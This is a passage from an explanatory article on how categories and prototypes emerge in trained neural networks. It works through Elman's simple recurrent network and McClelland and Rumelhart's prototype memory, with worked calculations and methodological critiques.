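# How categories and prototypes arise in trained neural networks without being designed in

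## What does it mean for a category to emerge in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical elements connected to one another. Engineers train it on a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or labeling photographs, and training changes the strengths of the connections until the network does the task well. When researchers look inside a trained network, they often find that its internal states fall into groups that nobody programmed in. The states for nouns may lie apart from those for verbs, or the states for animals apart from those for plants. Within a group, some members are closer to the middle than others, much as people think of a sparrow as a more typical bird than a penguin.

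Psychologists and computer scientists began seriously studying how categories emerge in neural networks in the 1980s, because this emergence seemed to offer an alternative to the view that a mind works by applying explicit rules to symbols. The topic is still relevant beyond that debate because large language models are also neural networks, and their developers can find out which categories a model has formed only by studying it after training.

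### A network small enough to check by hand

The basic element is the unit, a rough stand-in for a neuron or a group of neurons. At any moment a unit has an activation, which is a single number. It sends that number to other units through connections, each of which multiplies it by another number, called a weight. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up and a negative one pushes it down. People call these networks connectionist because what they have learned is stored in the weights of their connections.

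*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) describes a network with four input units, which carry the sight of an object, and four output units, which carry its smell. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1), and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). Each output unit multiplies the four input activations by its four weights and adds up the results. The first output unit has the weights −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25, so the rose gives it four contributions of −0.25, which add up to −1, the first value in the smell pattern. If the third input fails and reads 0, the sum is −0.75, which is weaker but still has the correct sign.

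Error-driven learning can find these weights without anyone working them out beforehand. Suppose that all of them start at zero. The first output unit then produces 0 where the target is −1, an error of −1. Learning changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times the activation of its input unit. With a fraction of 0.05, the four weights become −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.05, and the output moves to −0.2. The error is now −0.8, and the next step brings the output to −0.36. After ten steps the output is about −0.89, and the weights are approaching ±0.25. McClelland and colleagues illustrated learning with an even simpler rule, which changes a weight in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it connects. They warned that this rule can learn a whole set of patterns only when the patterns are uncorrelated. More sophisticated rules do not have this restriction.

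In general notation, unit *i* computes a net input

net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ aⱼ* + *bᵢ*

where *aⱼ* is the activation of unit *j*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight from *j* to *i*, and *bᵢ* is a constant, the bias. An activation function, often an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the net input into the unit's activation. An objective function *O* measures how far the outputs lie from their targets, for instance as the sum of the squared differences. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

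Δ*wᵢⱼ* = −ε ∂*O*/∂*wᵢⱼ*

with ε as the size of the step. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, regard the objective function as more important than the learning rule, since the rule is only a means of improving the objective.

The rose network has nothing between its inputs and its outputs. Most networks of interest have at least one hidden layer between them, made up of units that connect only to other units. The programmer decides what the input units stand for and which outputs count as correct, but sets no target for a hidden unit. Back-propagation, the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made famous in 1986, can train hidden units without such targets. It works backward through the weights from the error at the outputs to calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error. Training therefore determines what each hidden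 unit responds to, so the hidden layer is the natural place to look for categories that nobody designed in.

### Patterns as points

A network represents each input as a pattern of activation across its hidden units. With three hidden units, the pattern is a list of three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. With three hundred units, the space has three hundred dimensions and is impossible to picture, but the distance between two points is calculated the same way. The table below gives invented activations for four words in a network with three hidden units, and the distance between each pair.

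| Word | Hidden activations | to sparrow | to robin | to penguin | to hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| robin | 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| penguin | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.81 |
| hammer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 0 |

The distances are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each unit. The other common measure is the cosine of the angle between two patterns, as seen from the origin. It is the sum of their unit-by-unit products divided by the product of their lengths. Sparrow and robin have a cosine of 0.99, and sparrow and hammer have one of 0.30. The two measures can disagree because cosine ignores how strong a pattern is. If every activation for the sparrow dropped by half, the new pattern would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the old one but would lie 0.60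 away from it, farther than the penguin.

Closeness matters because the next layer computes weighted sums of the hidden activations, so two nearby points tend to produce similar sums and hence similar outputs. Rogers and McClelland treat this as the basic mechanism by which a network extends what it has learned to new cases.

Comparing two networks is harder because the axes of the space defined by their hidden units have no fixed meaning. Swapping a network's first and third hidden units, along with all their weights, would move the points in this space without changing the network's behavior. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) illustrates more generally that two sets of points can look quite different until one of them is rotated. If one network has three hidden units and another has ten, they have no shared axes. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that without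 common dimensions, nobody could determine, even in principle, whether two such spaces were alike.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can be compared without using the axes of their activation spaces. For *m* inputs, each network has a table of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of activations, however many hidden units it has. The correlation between the two tables measures how closely the networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the correlation.

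They tried this on networks that sorted light readings from 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the readings in several ways, such as decimals or binary digits. For each coding, they trained five networks with three hidden units from different random starting weights. The distance tables of networks trained on the same coding all correlated above 0.87. Across the three codings based on the readings themselves, the correlations stayed above 0.8. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and again reported similar representations.

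This shows that such comparisons are possible, but it is weaker evidence about where the agreement came from. All the networks had learned the same five labels, and the inputs were already alike before training. The distances in two of the codings correlated at nearly 1, and those in the binary coding correlated at about 0.6 with both. The agreement also does not hold everywhere. Townsend (2023) extended the method to simple face-recognition networks, where the relations between categories could vary from one network to the next.

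### Classes, categories and prototypes

A class is a group that people define, either by attaching labels or by writing the program that generates the data. Red, as Laakso and Cottrell used it, is a class. A category is a group found in the network, made up of inputs whose representations lie close together or which the network treats alike. The idea of treating inputs alike follows research on human categories, in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1976) described classification as treating non-identical stimuli as equivalent.

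Class and category need not match. People class whales with mammals, but a network trained only on body shapes could easily group them with fish. Two inputs can also meet one half of the definition but not the other, since a network may give them the same output even when they are far apart in its hidden layer, so it helps to state which test was applied.

Human categories have blurred edges. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people who judged borderline cases twice, such as whether an olive is a fruit, changed their minds up to 22 percent of the time. Even clear members differ in typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. In *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, Uyeda and Mandler (1980) had 50 students rate each of thirty birds from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Sparrow and robin both averaged 2.16, chicken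 4.32 and vulture 4.74. Penguin was not on their list, but the textbook puts it with the ostrich among the very atypical birds.

People do not agree perfectly about how typical the members of a category are. Uyeda and Mandler's typicality ratings for birds correlated at 0.71 with those Rosch collected five years earlier, compared with 0.94 for clothing. A network that ranks birds somewhat differently from one group of people may therefore differ no more than a second group of people would.

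A prototype is the central or most typical pattern of a category. *Categorisation* (Evans and Green, 2006) describes two ways psychologists have used the word, either for an abstract summary of the members' main characteristics or for an actual member that serves as the best example. The first sense is more useful for networks because the central pattern need not match any exemplar (a single training example). In the table above, the average of the three birds is (0.73, 0.80, 0.20), which matches none of them. The robin lies 0.16 from this average, the sparrow 0.19 and the penguin 0.32, so distance from the average measures how typical each bird is. The penguin, the least typical, is also the closest to the hammer. This fits the finding in *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) that, for people, the most prototypical members share the most attributes with their own category and the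 fewest with others.

McClelland and colleagues' 1986 chapter gives a more vivid example, a small network that held facts about the members of two invented street gangs. When they activated the unit for one gang, the Jets, the units for single, in his twenties and junior high school education came to dominate, because each property was true of nine of the fifteen Jets. No Jet had all three. The modelers had wired in the facts about each man by hand, but not a description of the typical Jet.

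### What "emergent" means here

A category is emergent in a neural network when it is a property of the whole set of trained weights and arises through many small adjustments, none of which refers to it. A traditional language program, by contrast, might contain a line stating that *dog* is a noun, so anyone could point to the category and remove it by deleting that line. The trained network has no such line. Rogers and McClelland compare emergence to the formation of a honeycomb. On their account, each bee merely extrudes wax while its neighbors do the same, and the pressure from all sides produces regular hexagons without a plan.

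A small network that stores two objects shows why the whole set of weights matters. McClelland and colleagues taught the rose network the sight and smell of a steak as a second pair of patterns by adding the weights for the steak to those for the rose. In the sum, eight of the sixteen weights cancel to zero and the other eight are +0.5 or −0.5. The network still produces the correct smell for each object, but no weight belongs to the rose or the steak alone, because each of the eight remaining weights helps produce both smells. Units can be shared in the same way. In the distributed representations that Hinton (1986) described, many units together represent each thing, and each of those units also helps represent many other things.

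These ideas come from the parallel distributed processing group, led by Rumelhart and McClelland, which published two volumes under that name in 1986. The group drew on older work, including Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. It argued against the assumption that orderly behavior requires stored rules, many of them innate. One of its models of memory built up the average of noisy examples in its weights. In 1990, Jeff Elman showed that a network trained only to predict the next word learned to separate nouns from verbs.

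A category that is missing from a program's rules may still have come from another source. Most importantly, then, saying that a category "emerged" does not mean that it came from nowhere. It also does not mean that the category appeared suddenly or cannot be explained.

### Where the structure could come from

The categories may come from the training data. If things with feathers usually also have wings, a network that has to predict one from the other will learn the connection, and it may group birds together because they share these features in the examples. When a researcher writes a program to generate the examples, as Elman did for his sentences, the data already reflect the researcher's own classes.

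The coding of the inputs can do the same less visibly. If the programmer gives the robin and the sparrow overlapping input patterns, their hidden patterns will tend to lie close together before any learning. Elman guarded against this by assigning each word an arbitrary pattern. One of Laakso and Cottrell's codings looked uninformative but still carried information. They replaced each color sample with its number in the list, from 001 to 627, and fed the network the three digits. But the list was ordered by color, beginning with 115 reds and then 120 yellows, so a sample's number revealed much about its color.

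Another influence is the architecture, which includes how many hidden units the network has, which units connect to which, and what activation function they use. A hidden layer too small to give every input an unrelated pattern forces inputs to share, and some ways of sharing suit the task better than others.

The training objective and procedure matter too, including the random starting weights and when training stops. Training a network to output the label *bird* for both sparrows and penguins pushes it to treat them alike, while training it only to reproduce its input does not. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* therefore first trained networks only to reproduce eight simple lines and measured the distances between the hidden patterns, as a baseline for judging what category training added.

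Finally, the analyst's method can produce apparent structure. Hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest points into groups and those groups into larger ones, produces a tree from any set of points, including random ones. The choice between distance and cosine can change which items count as neighbors, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a commentary on such measures, criticizes the literature for having many competing methods but no agreement on what it means for two systems to be alike. An untrained control is a partial safeguard. The analyst runs the same analysis on the same network with random weights and checks how much of the tree is already there.

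## How did Elman's network come to sort words into classes?

The networks described so far take in each input whole and keep nothing of it when the next one arrives. They are poorly suited to language, where the likely next word depends on the words before it. One remedy is to give every position in a sentence its own set of input units and present all the words at once. Elman (1990) raised several objections to this in *Finding Structure in Time*. The most serious was that it makes the same pattern look different when it occurs at a different time. For example, 011100000 and 000111000 have the same shape, shifted by two places, but they share only one active unit, so a network treats them as largely unrelated.

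Elman's alternative was to feed the network's previous state back to it as extra input. Michael Jordan had proposed a similar network in 1986 that fed its outputs back as inputs. Elman fed back the hidden activations instead, and his design became known as the simple recurrent network.

### One time step

The network has the usual input, hidden and output layers, plus a layer of context units, one for each hidden unit. Suppose the sentence is *lion eat man* (the words in Elman's artificial language have no endings) and *eat* has just arrived. The input units take on the pattern for *eat*. The context units hold the hidden activations that *lion* produced one step earlier. Both sets of units feed the hidden layer through trainable weights:

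**h**(*t*) = *f*(**W** **x**(*t*) + **V** **h**(*t* − 1) + **b**)

Here **x**(*t*) is the pattern for the current word, **W** holds the weights from the input units, **V** holds the weights from the context units, **b** holds the biases, and *f* is the S-shaped activation function. At the first step there is no earlier state, so every context unit is set to 0.5.

The hidden activations feed the output layer in the same way, and the output is a prediction of the next word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, *man*, and back-propagation adjusts the weights a little. Finally, each hidden unit passes its activation to its own context unit over a connection with a fixed weight of 1.0, so the context unit holds a copy. The network then receives *man* as input and repeats the process.

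Suppose, using invented numbers, that one hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 after *lion* and 0.2 after *man*, and that the context unit holding its copy connects to a second hidden unit with a weight of +2. If *eat* itself contributes −1 to the second unit, the net input is 0.8 after *lion* and −0.6 after *man*. The S-shaped function turns these into activations of 0.69 and 0.35, so *eat* produces a different pattern depending on the word before it. This difference matters in Elman's language because lions eat people, animals and food, while people eat only food.

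Each hidden pattern retains some information from the one before it, so the context can reach back over several words. It holds information that training has shaped solely to improve prediction, not a list of those words.

### Prediction errors in a stream of letters

Elman tried the design on letters before he tried it on words. In one simulation he put the consonants *b*, *d* and *g* in random order, then replaced each *b* with *ba*, each *d* with *dii* and each *g* with *guuu*. He coded each letter as six bits, each standing for a feature such as being a consonant. After 200 passes through the sequence, the error was low for the vowels, which follow from the consonant, and high for the consonants. But the bit that marked consonants stayed accurate throughout, so the output indicated when a consonant was due, though not which one. Elman had built the class of consonants into the coding,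 so the network had to learn only when a consonant would appear.

A second simulation removed that help. A program built 200 sentences from 15 words, ran them together without spaces, and replaced each of the 4,963 letters with a random five-bit code. A network with 20 hidden units went through the stream ten times. Its error in predicting the next letter was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, because few letters can follow *yea*, while many can follow the complete word *years*. The peaks in error therefore roughly mark where words begin. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* turns this into a rule that divides speech just before any sound that is surprising in its context.

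This is only a rough guide to word boundaries, because after the letters *the* the word may be over or may continue as *they*, and two words that often occur together can look like one. Elman claimed only that a stream of letters contains information about word boundaries and that a simple recurrent network can extract it. He did not offer the simulation as a model of how children learn words, since children also hear words in situations that help give them meaning.

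### Twenty-nine words and ten thousand sentences

For the word simulation, Elman wrote a program to generate sentences from 18 nouns and 11 verbs, which he had sorted into classes such as human nouns, food nouns and verbs of perception. The program picked a sentence template at random and filled each slot with a random word of the right class. One template consisted of a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, and could produce *woman eat bread*. The program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words this way and joined them end to end without marking where one stopped and the next began.

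The published details are slightly inconsistent. The text gives the number of templates as 15, but the table lists 16. The total number of words is 27,534 in one place and 27,354 in another. If the program used the 16 templates equally often, the expected total is 27,500. One sequence in the printed sample of training data, *dog move mouse*, fits none of the templates, so anything worked out from the table is approximate.

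Each word was a string of 31 bits with a single bit switched on, a different one for each word. Any two of these strings are orthogonal (the cosine between them is 0). The string for *boy* was therefore no closer to the string for *girl* than to the string for *smash*, so the inputs contained no information about which words belonged together. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman explained that he chose this coding partly to make learning harder, and reported that randomly chosen codes that spread each word over many units gave similar results.

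The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. The hidden layer was almost five times the size of the input layer, easily large enough to give each word an unrelated pattern. The network went through the whole stream six times, making about 165,000 predictions.

### Scoring predictions that cannot be exact

After training, the error between the network's output and the actual next word was 0.88. A network that switches off all its output units scores 1.0, and networks learn to do that quickly. The error stayed high because the next word is partly random. After *woman*, it could be any of the 11 verbs, and training cannot reveal which one the program picked. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), a textbook that discusses the simulation, calls exact next-word prediction impossible for the same reason.

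Some of the error was unavoidable, because more than one word could come next. If four words are equally likely, a network does best by setting each of their output units to 0.25. Whichever word then arrives, the squared differences are 0.75² for its unit and 0.25² for each of the other three. These add up to 0.75, which has a square root of 0.87. With ten equally likely words, the result is 0.95. The same calculation over the whole template table gives the best possible predictor an error of about 0.9, so an error of 0.88 leaves little room for improvement.

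Training on actual next words nevertheless teaches the network their probabilities. Suppose that a certain word follows with probability *p* and that its output unit has activation *y*. The average squared error on that unit is

*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *y* is 2(*y* − *p*), so the error is smallest when *y* equals *p*. A network that minimizes squared error will therefore tend to activate each output unit in proportion to how often its word comes next.

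Elman tested whether the network's outputs matched the probabilities of each possible next word. For each word in the stream, he found all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted which words came next. This gave him a list of 31 probabilities to compare with the 31 outputs. The error measured against these true frequencies was 0.053. The network's outputs did not have to add up to 1, as probabilities do, so he also calculated the cosine between the two lists, which ignores their overall size. It averaged 0.916, an angle of about 24 degrees. The simple recurrent network in *Order matters* (2018), a later version of the design that learned from speech to young children, avoided this complication because its outputs always added up to 1.

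These scores are good evidence that the network learned which words follow which, since random weights would not produce them. They do not measure how it would handle new sentences, because Elman computed them on the training data. Testing it on a new batch from the same program would hardly have been stricter, because the templates allow only about 650 different sentences. If the program used all templates equally often, roughly 95 percent of those would have appeared at least once among the 10,000 training sentences.

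### Why prediction groups words

The templates determine which verbs can follow a noun at the start of a sentence. Human nouns can precede six classes of verb, animal nouns three, aggressor nouns (*dragon*, *monster* and *lion*) two, and inanimate nouns one. Some words belong to more than one class. *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* lists the members of each class, and its list of animal nouns includes the humans and the aggressors as well as *cat*, *mouse* and *dog*. The table below combines these lists with Elman's templates and assumes that the program used all templates equally often. For each noun, it gives the percentage of sentences starting with that noun in which the verb comes from each class.

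| First word | eat | smell, see | break, smash | think, sleep, exist | see, chase, like | move, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 33 |
| cat | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| lion | 63 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Woman*, *girl* and *boy* would have the same row as *man*, so the ideal output at the start of a sentence is the same for all four. Since the output layer receives only the hidden activations, the network can most easily produce the same output for all four words by giving them nearly the same hidden pattern.

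Back-propagation moves the patterns in that direction. Each word has its own 150 weights, which run from its input unit to the hidden layer and change only when the word occurs. The size and direction of each change depend on the gap between the predicted and the actual next word. *Man* and *boy* start with unrelated random weights, but over many sentences the same verbs follow both, so the errors push both sets of weights the same way, even though no step in the process refers to a class of human nouns. The errors after *rock* push its weights in a different direction.

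Methods other than neural networks can also recover these classes. Zhang generated sentences from the same templates and sorted the words using only counts of which word follows which. This method separated the classes correctly with 10,000 sentences and even with 2,000, but with 1,000 it made mistakes, such as putting *cat* with the humans. So most of the relevant information lies in pairs of neighboring words, and the network's achievement was to learn it as a by-product of prediction. Because Elman had put the classes into the templates himself, it is also open to question whether the network discovered them.

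### The tree

To see what the hidden layer had learned, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more, and saved the hidden pattern for each occurrence of a word. He then averaged the patterns for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages.

The resulting tree splits first into nouns and verbs. The verbs divide by whether a direct object is necessary, optional or impossible, and the nouns divide into animate and inanimate. Among the animates, humans are separate from animals, and the large animals (*dragon*, *monster* and *lion*) are separate from *cat*, *mouse* and *dog*. The inanimates form three groups: food, breakable things, and the rest (*book*, *rock* and *car*).

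*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of the field, lists this kind of clustering among the methods that Elman's work introduced. But Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, traces it to a suggestion that Stephen Hanson made to Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used it in 1987 to show that a text-to-speech network separated vowels from consonants.

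Elman named the branches of the tree. The network received only strings of bits in a certain order, with no access to the things the words referred to, such as lions or bread. Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The tree shows that words which occur in similar places have similar hidden patterns. In this language, those words also happen to have similar meanings.

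The tree also reflects more than which verbs follow which nouns. If we compare nouns by the individual verbs that can follow them at the start of a sentence, *cat* is much closer to *man* (a cosine of 0.94) than to *lion* (0.71), yet the tree puts *cat* with *lion*. One possible reason is that the network must also predict the third word. A cat or a lion can chase any animate being, but a man usually chases another human. The hidden pattern for the first noun therefore has to carry information that becomes useful only two words later.

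The split between food and breakable things is harder to explain by prediction. The same words can follow *bread* and *glass*. Only *move* or *break* can follow either word at the start of a sentence, and at the end, the next word begins an unrelated sentence. They differ in which words can come before them, since *bread* can follow *eat* and *glass* can follow *smash*. The context units carry the previous word's hidden pattern forward, so this difference appears in the hidden layer whether or not it helps with prediction. Some of the tree's branches may therefore not depend on learning at all.

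### The averaging problem

A word's hidden pattern depends heavily on the words before it, and words of the same class follow the same kinds of words. Averaging a word's patterns over all its contexts could therefore give a result close to the averages for other words in its class, even in a network that had learned nothing. Tony Plate suggested this possibility to Elman, who reported it in a footnote.

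Some simple algebra shows how this could happen. Ignore the curve of the activation function, and treat the average pattern for a word as the sum of two parts, **r** from the word's own input weights and **c** from its average context. In an untrained network, the **r** parts are random and unrelated. *Bread* and *cookie* occur in the same slots, so their **c** parts are equal and only their **r** parts separate them. *Bread* and *rock* differ in both. If each **r** lies at a typical squared distance *s* from any other, then on average

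*bread* to *cookie*: *s*

*bread* to *rock*: *s* + |**c**₁ − **c**₂|²

where **c**₁ and **c**₂ are the average contexts of *bread* and *rock*. Words of the same class are closer on average, and no weight has changed. How clearly a tree would show this depends on how large the context part is compared with the word's own part.

Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences without averaging them first. Linguists call each occurrence of a word a token and the word itself a type. The 10,000 sentences contained about 27,500 tokens of 29 types. If the types are real groups in the hidden layer, every token of *boy* should lie closer to other tokens of *boy* than to any token of *girl*.

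Elman ran this second analysis on all the tokens. The tree was too large to print, but he reported that its upper part matched the first tree and that no token appeared in another word's branch. Tokens of the same word were very similar but never identical, and they differed systematically. Tokens of *boy* that began a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those that ended one, and the sentence-ending tokens were grouped further by the words before them. Tokens of *girl* were arranged in much the same way. A single hidden pattern thus indicates both the word and roughly where it occurred. Elman noted that symbolic programs usually need a separate mechanism for this, such as attaching an index to each mention of John.

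The check rules out the possibility that averaging had blended tokens which were really scattered among different words, but it cannot show that learning produced the classes. In the algebra above, tokens of the same word stay together whenever **r** is large compared with the variation in context, and that can also be true of random weights. Kolen points to a network of the same design whose hidden patterns already clustered by the most recent symbol before any training.

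The agreement in the upper part of the tree does not settle the matter either. Once the procedure has grouped all the tokens of *bread* into one branch and all those of *cookie* into another, it must calculate the distance between the two branches. Common versions of hierarchical clustering do this by averaging over the branches' members, which brings back the averages that Plate distrusted. The missing control is a tree drawn in the same way from the same network before training.

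### A word the network had never seen

Elman also tested how the network would classify a new word. He froze the trained weights and invented the word *zog*, with a string of bits that no other word had used. He then generated another 10,000 sentences with *zog* wherever *man* could have occurred, ran them through the network once, and averaged and clustered the hidden patterns as before. *Zog* took *man*'s place in the tree, among the words for humans. Elman compared this to the way people use word order to make intelligent guesses about what an unfamiliar word means.

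The result is less surprising in light of how the weights learn. Elman does not say which bits *zog* had, but the obvious choice was one of the two spare ones. The input unit for a spare bit was at 0 throughout training, so the 150 weights leading from it would never have moved from their random starting values. In his 1998 paper, Elman wrote that the weights from an unused input tend toward 0. Either way, *zog* itself told the hidden layer nothing about what kind of word it was. Its hidden pattern was roughly

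*f*(**V** **h**(*t* − 1) + **b**)

with, at most, some random noise from the untrained weights. That is what the network would compute if no word had arrived at all, so *zog*'s place in the tree must come almost entirely from its context.

The context is much more informative at the end of a sentence than at the start. After *lion eat*, the next word must be a person, an animal or food, and the hidden pattern reflects this before the word arrives. At the start, the context can indicate little more than that a noun comes next. According to the template table, about three quarters of the occurrences of *man* are at the start of a sentence. *Zog*'s position therefore depends on an average taken mostly over the less informative contexts, which makes it especially vulnerable to Plate's objection. Elman did not report the simple control of leaving the input blank wherever *man* should be and checking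 whether the blank is also grouped with the words for humans.

The test shows that context is enough for a network with trained weights to place an unknown word. Because the weights were frozen throughout the test, the result does not show that the network learned anything about *zog*.

A better test of whether a network generalizes is how it handles a familiar word in an unfamiliar position. Elman's 1998 paper describes a network trained on 1,000 sentences in which *boy* was never a direct object, although words like *girl* and *Bob* were. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network closely matched the data, favoring the other human nouns over *boy* as the next word after *the girl talks to*. After 10,000 trials, it also gave *boy* as an acceptable next word.

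Elman's explanation was that *boy* shares its other contexts with the human nouns, such as being the subject of *eat* and *give*, so it acquires a similar hidden pattern and inherits their behavior. This accounts well for what the network predicts after *boy*. It is less clear how it accounts for the prediction of *boy* itself, which depends on different weights, those leading into the output unit for *boy*. Elman also found that the generalization depends on how common the word is. When *boy* is rare, the network tends to predict it as a direct object even though it never appeared as one in training. When *boy* occurs often in every other position, the network is less likely to do so.

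## How does a network that sees only examples come to store a prototype?

Elman's tree showed which words his network grouped together, but not which word was most typical of each group. Psychologists had been studying typical members with artificial categories since the 1960s. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made a prototype by scattering dots at random, then made distorted versions by moving the dots by random amounts. People learned to sort the distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes themselves. Under some conditions, they then classified the unseen prototype more accurately than the distortions they had studied, according to *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985).

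*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) reports that people usually do best on the patterns they studied when tested immediately, but that after a long delay their accuracy on those patterns falls to about the same level as their accuracy on the prototype, or below it. Many psychologists concluded that memory forms a summary of each category that outlasts the examples. But people still do better on studied patterns than on new ones, so they must retain something about individual examples too. McClelland and Rumelhart set out to explain both results with a single set of weights.

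### A memory made of weights

Their model is a module of units in which each unit connects to all the others but not to itself. A unit receives external input from outside the module, such as the sight of a dog, and internal input from the other units. Its net input is the sum of the two:

net*ᵢ* = *eᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ aⱼ*

where *eᵢ* is the external input and the sum is the internal input. A positive net input moves the unit's activation toward +1 and a negative one moves it toward −1, while decay pulls it back toward 0. The module repeats this for 50 cycles, by which time the activations have stopped changing.

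Learning then follows the delta rule, which compares the two kinds of input:

δ*ᵢ* = *eᵢ* − Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ aⱼ*

Δ*wᵢⱼ* = *S* δ*ᵢ aⱼ*

with δ*ᵢ* as the error and *S* as the size of the step.

The module learns by the same rule as the rose network, but its target is its own input instead of a separate pattern like the smell, so it needs no labels. It learns to predict each element of a pattern from the others, which is why part of a pattern can later bring back the rest.

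In their first demonstration, McClelland and Rumelhart presented one pattern of +1s and −1s to a module of eight units. The activations settled at a magnitude of 0.5 before training and 0.7 after ten presentations. These values fit the purpose of the learning rule, which is to make each unit's internal input match its external input. If activation grows and decays at equal rates, a unit with a positive net input *n* settles at *n*/(1 + *n*). An external input of 1 alone gives 0.5. Once the internal input also reaches 1, *n* is 2 and the activation is 0.67.

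The memory trace of an experience is the set of weight changes it causes. Most of each change soon decays, but a fixed part remains and adds to what earlier experiences left in the same weights.

### Fifty dogs

To see what such a memory does with a category, McClelland and Rumelhart imagined a boy who meets many dogs, each once and with a different name. They used a module of 24 units, 8 for the name and 16 for the dog's appearance. The prototype was a random pattern of 16 values, each +1 or −1. For each dog, they flipped the sign of each value with a probability of 0.2, which changes about three values on average, and added a random name. They presented 50 such dogs to the module.

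This is enough to learn the prototype because, on average, a dog resembles the prototype more than it resembles another dog. Each element of a dog has the same sign as the prototype with probability 0.8 and the opposite sign with probability 0.2. If we count a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1, the average is 0.6, which is the average correlation between a dog and the prototype. Two dogs match on an element if neither has it flipped (0.64) or both do (0.04), so they match with probability 0.68 and differ with probability 0.32. Their average correlation is therefore only 0.36.

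The same calculation applies to the weights. Any two units have either equal or opposite signs in the prototype, and each dog preserves this relation with probability 0.68. Over 50 dogs, about 34 push the weight between the two units in the prototype's direction and 16 push it the other way. This leaves a surplus of 18, which typically varies by about 7 through chance. Between a name unit and an appearance unit, the expected surplus is 0 because the names are random. Under the delta rule, the pushes get smaller as the error shrinks, but the surplus still tends to determine the sign of each weight.

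After training, the module responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it and could complete the prototype from a part, but it had not linked the prototype to any name. The most recent dogs left visible irregularities in the weights because no later dogs had corrected their effects.

However, the simulation did not exclude the prototype from training. Each dog had a 0.8¹⁶ chance, or about 2.8%, of having no flipped elements, so we would expect one or two exact copies of the prototype among the 50 dogs. This hardly affects the explanation, because the surplus comes from all 50 dogs, but it makes the simulation a weaker test than an experiment that withholds the prototype.

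### Dogs, cats and bagels in the same weights

Learning several categories at once is harder. McClelland and Rumelhart made prototypes for a dog, a cat and a bagel, each with its own name pattern. The dog and cat prototypes matched on 12 of their 16 visual elements (a correlation of 0.5), while the bagel was orthogonal to both. The module received 50 distorted versions of each prototype, in which every element, including those of the name, had a 0.1 probability of being flipped. Afterward, the module produced the correct visual prototype when given a name, and the correct name when given a visual prototype.

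Several prototypes can share the same weights because each trace contributes to recall only to the extent that the current input resembles it. Suppose a module added up the products of activations for the three prototypes, scaled so that a prototype on its own would give each of its units an internal input of magnitude 1. When the dog appears, the bagel's trace contributes nothing, because the two patterns are orthogonal, and the cat's trace contributes half its strength. A unit on which the dog and the cat agree therefore receives an input of magnitude 1.5, and a unit on which they differ receives 0.5. These inputs have the right signs, but the delta rule treats their differences in magnitude from 1 as errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, which keeps similar prototypes distinct.

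The names were unnecessary. In another run, McClelland and Rumelhart replaced every name with zeros, so the module had no information about which examples belonged together or how many categories there were. When given 4 of the 16 visual elements, it still filled in the other 12 correctly for each prototype. For the dog and the cat, two of the missing elements distinguish the animals, and these reached only 0.1 or 0.2, compared with 0.3 or more for almost all the missing elements that the animals share.

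If the module is shown only elements common to dogs and cats, the input supports both prototypes equally, so the response is a blend in which the shared elements are clear and the distinguishing ones are weak or absent. McClelland and Rumelhart noted that the module also had more trouble separating dogs from cats early in training, before the delta rule had corrected the overlap.

### Prototypes as stable states

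The module can complete patterns because its units act on one another until their activations settle. A pattern that the units keep reproducing is called a stable state. The effect is easiest to calculate in the simpler associative memory that John Hopfield described in 1982, where each unit becomes +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted sum.

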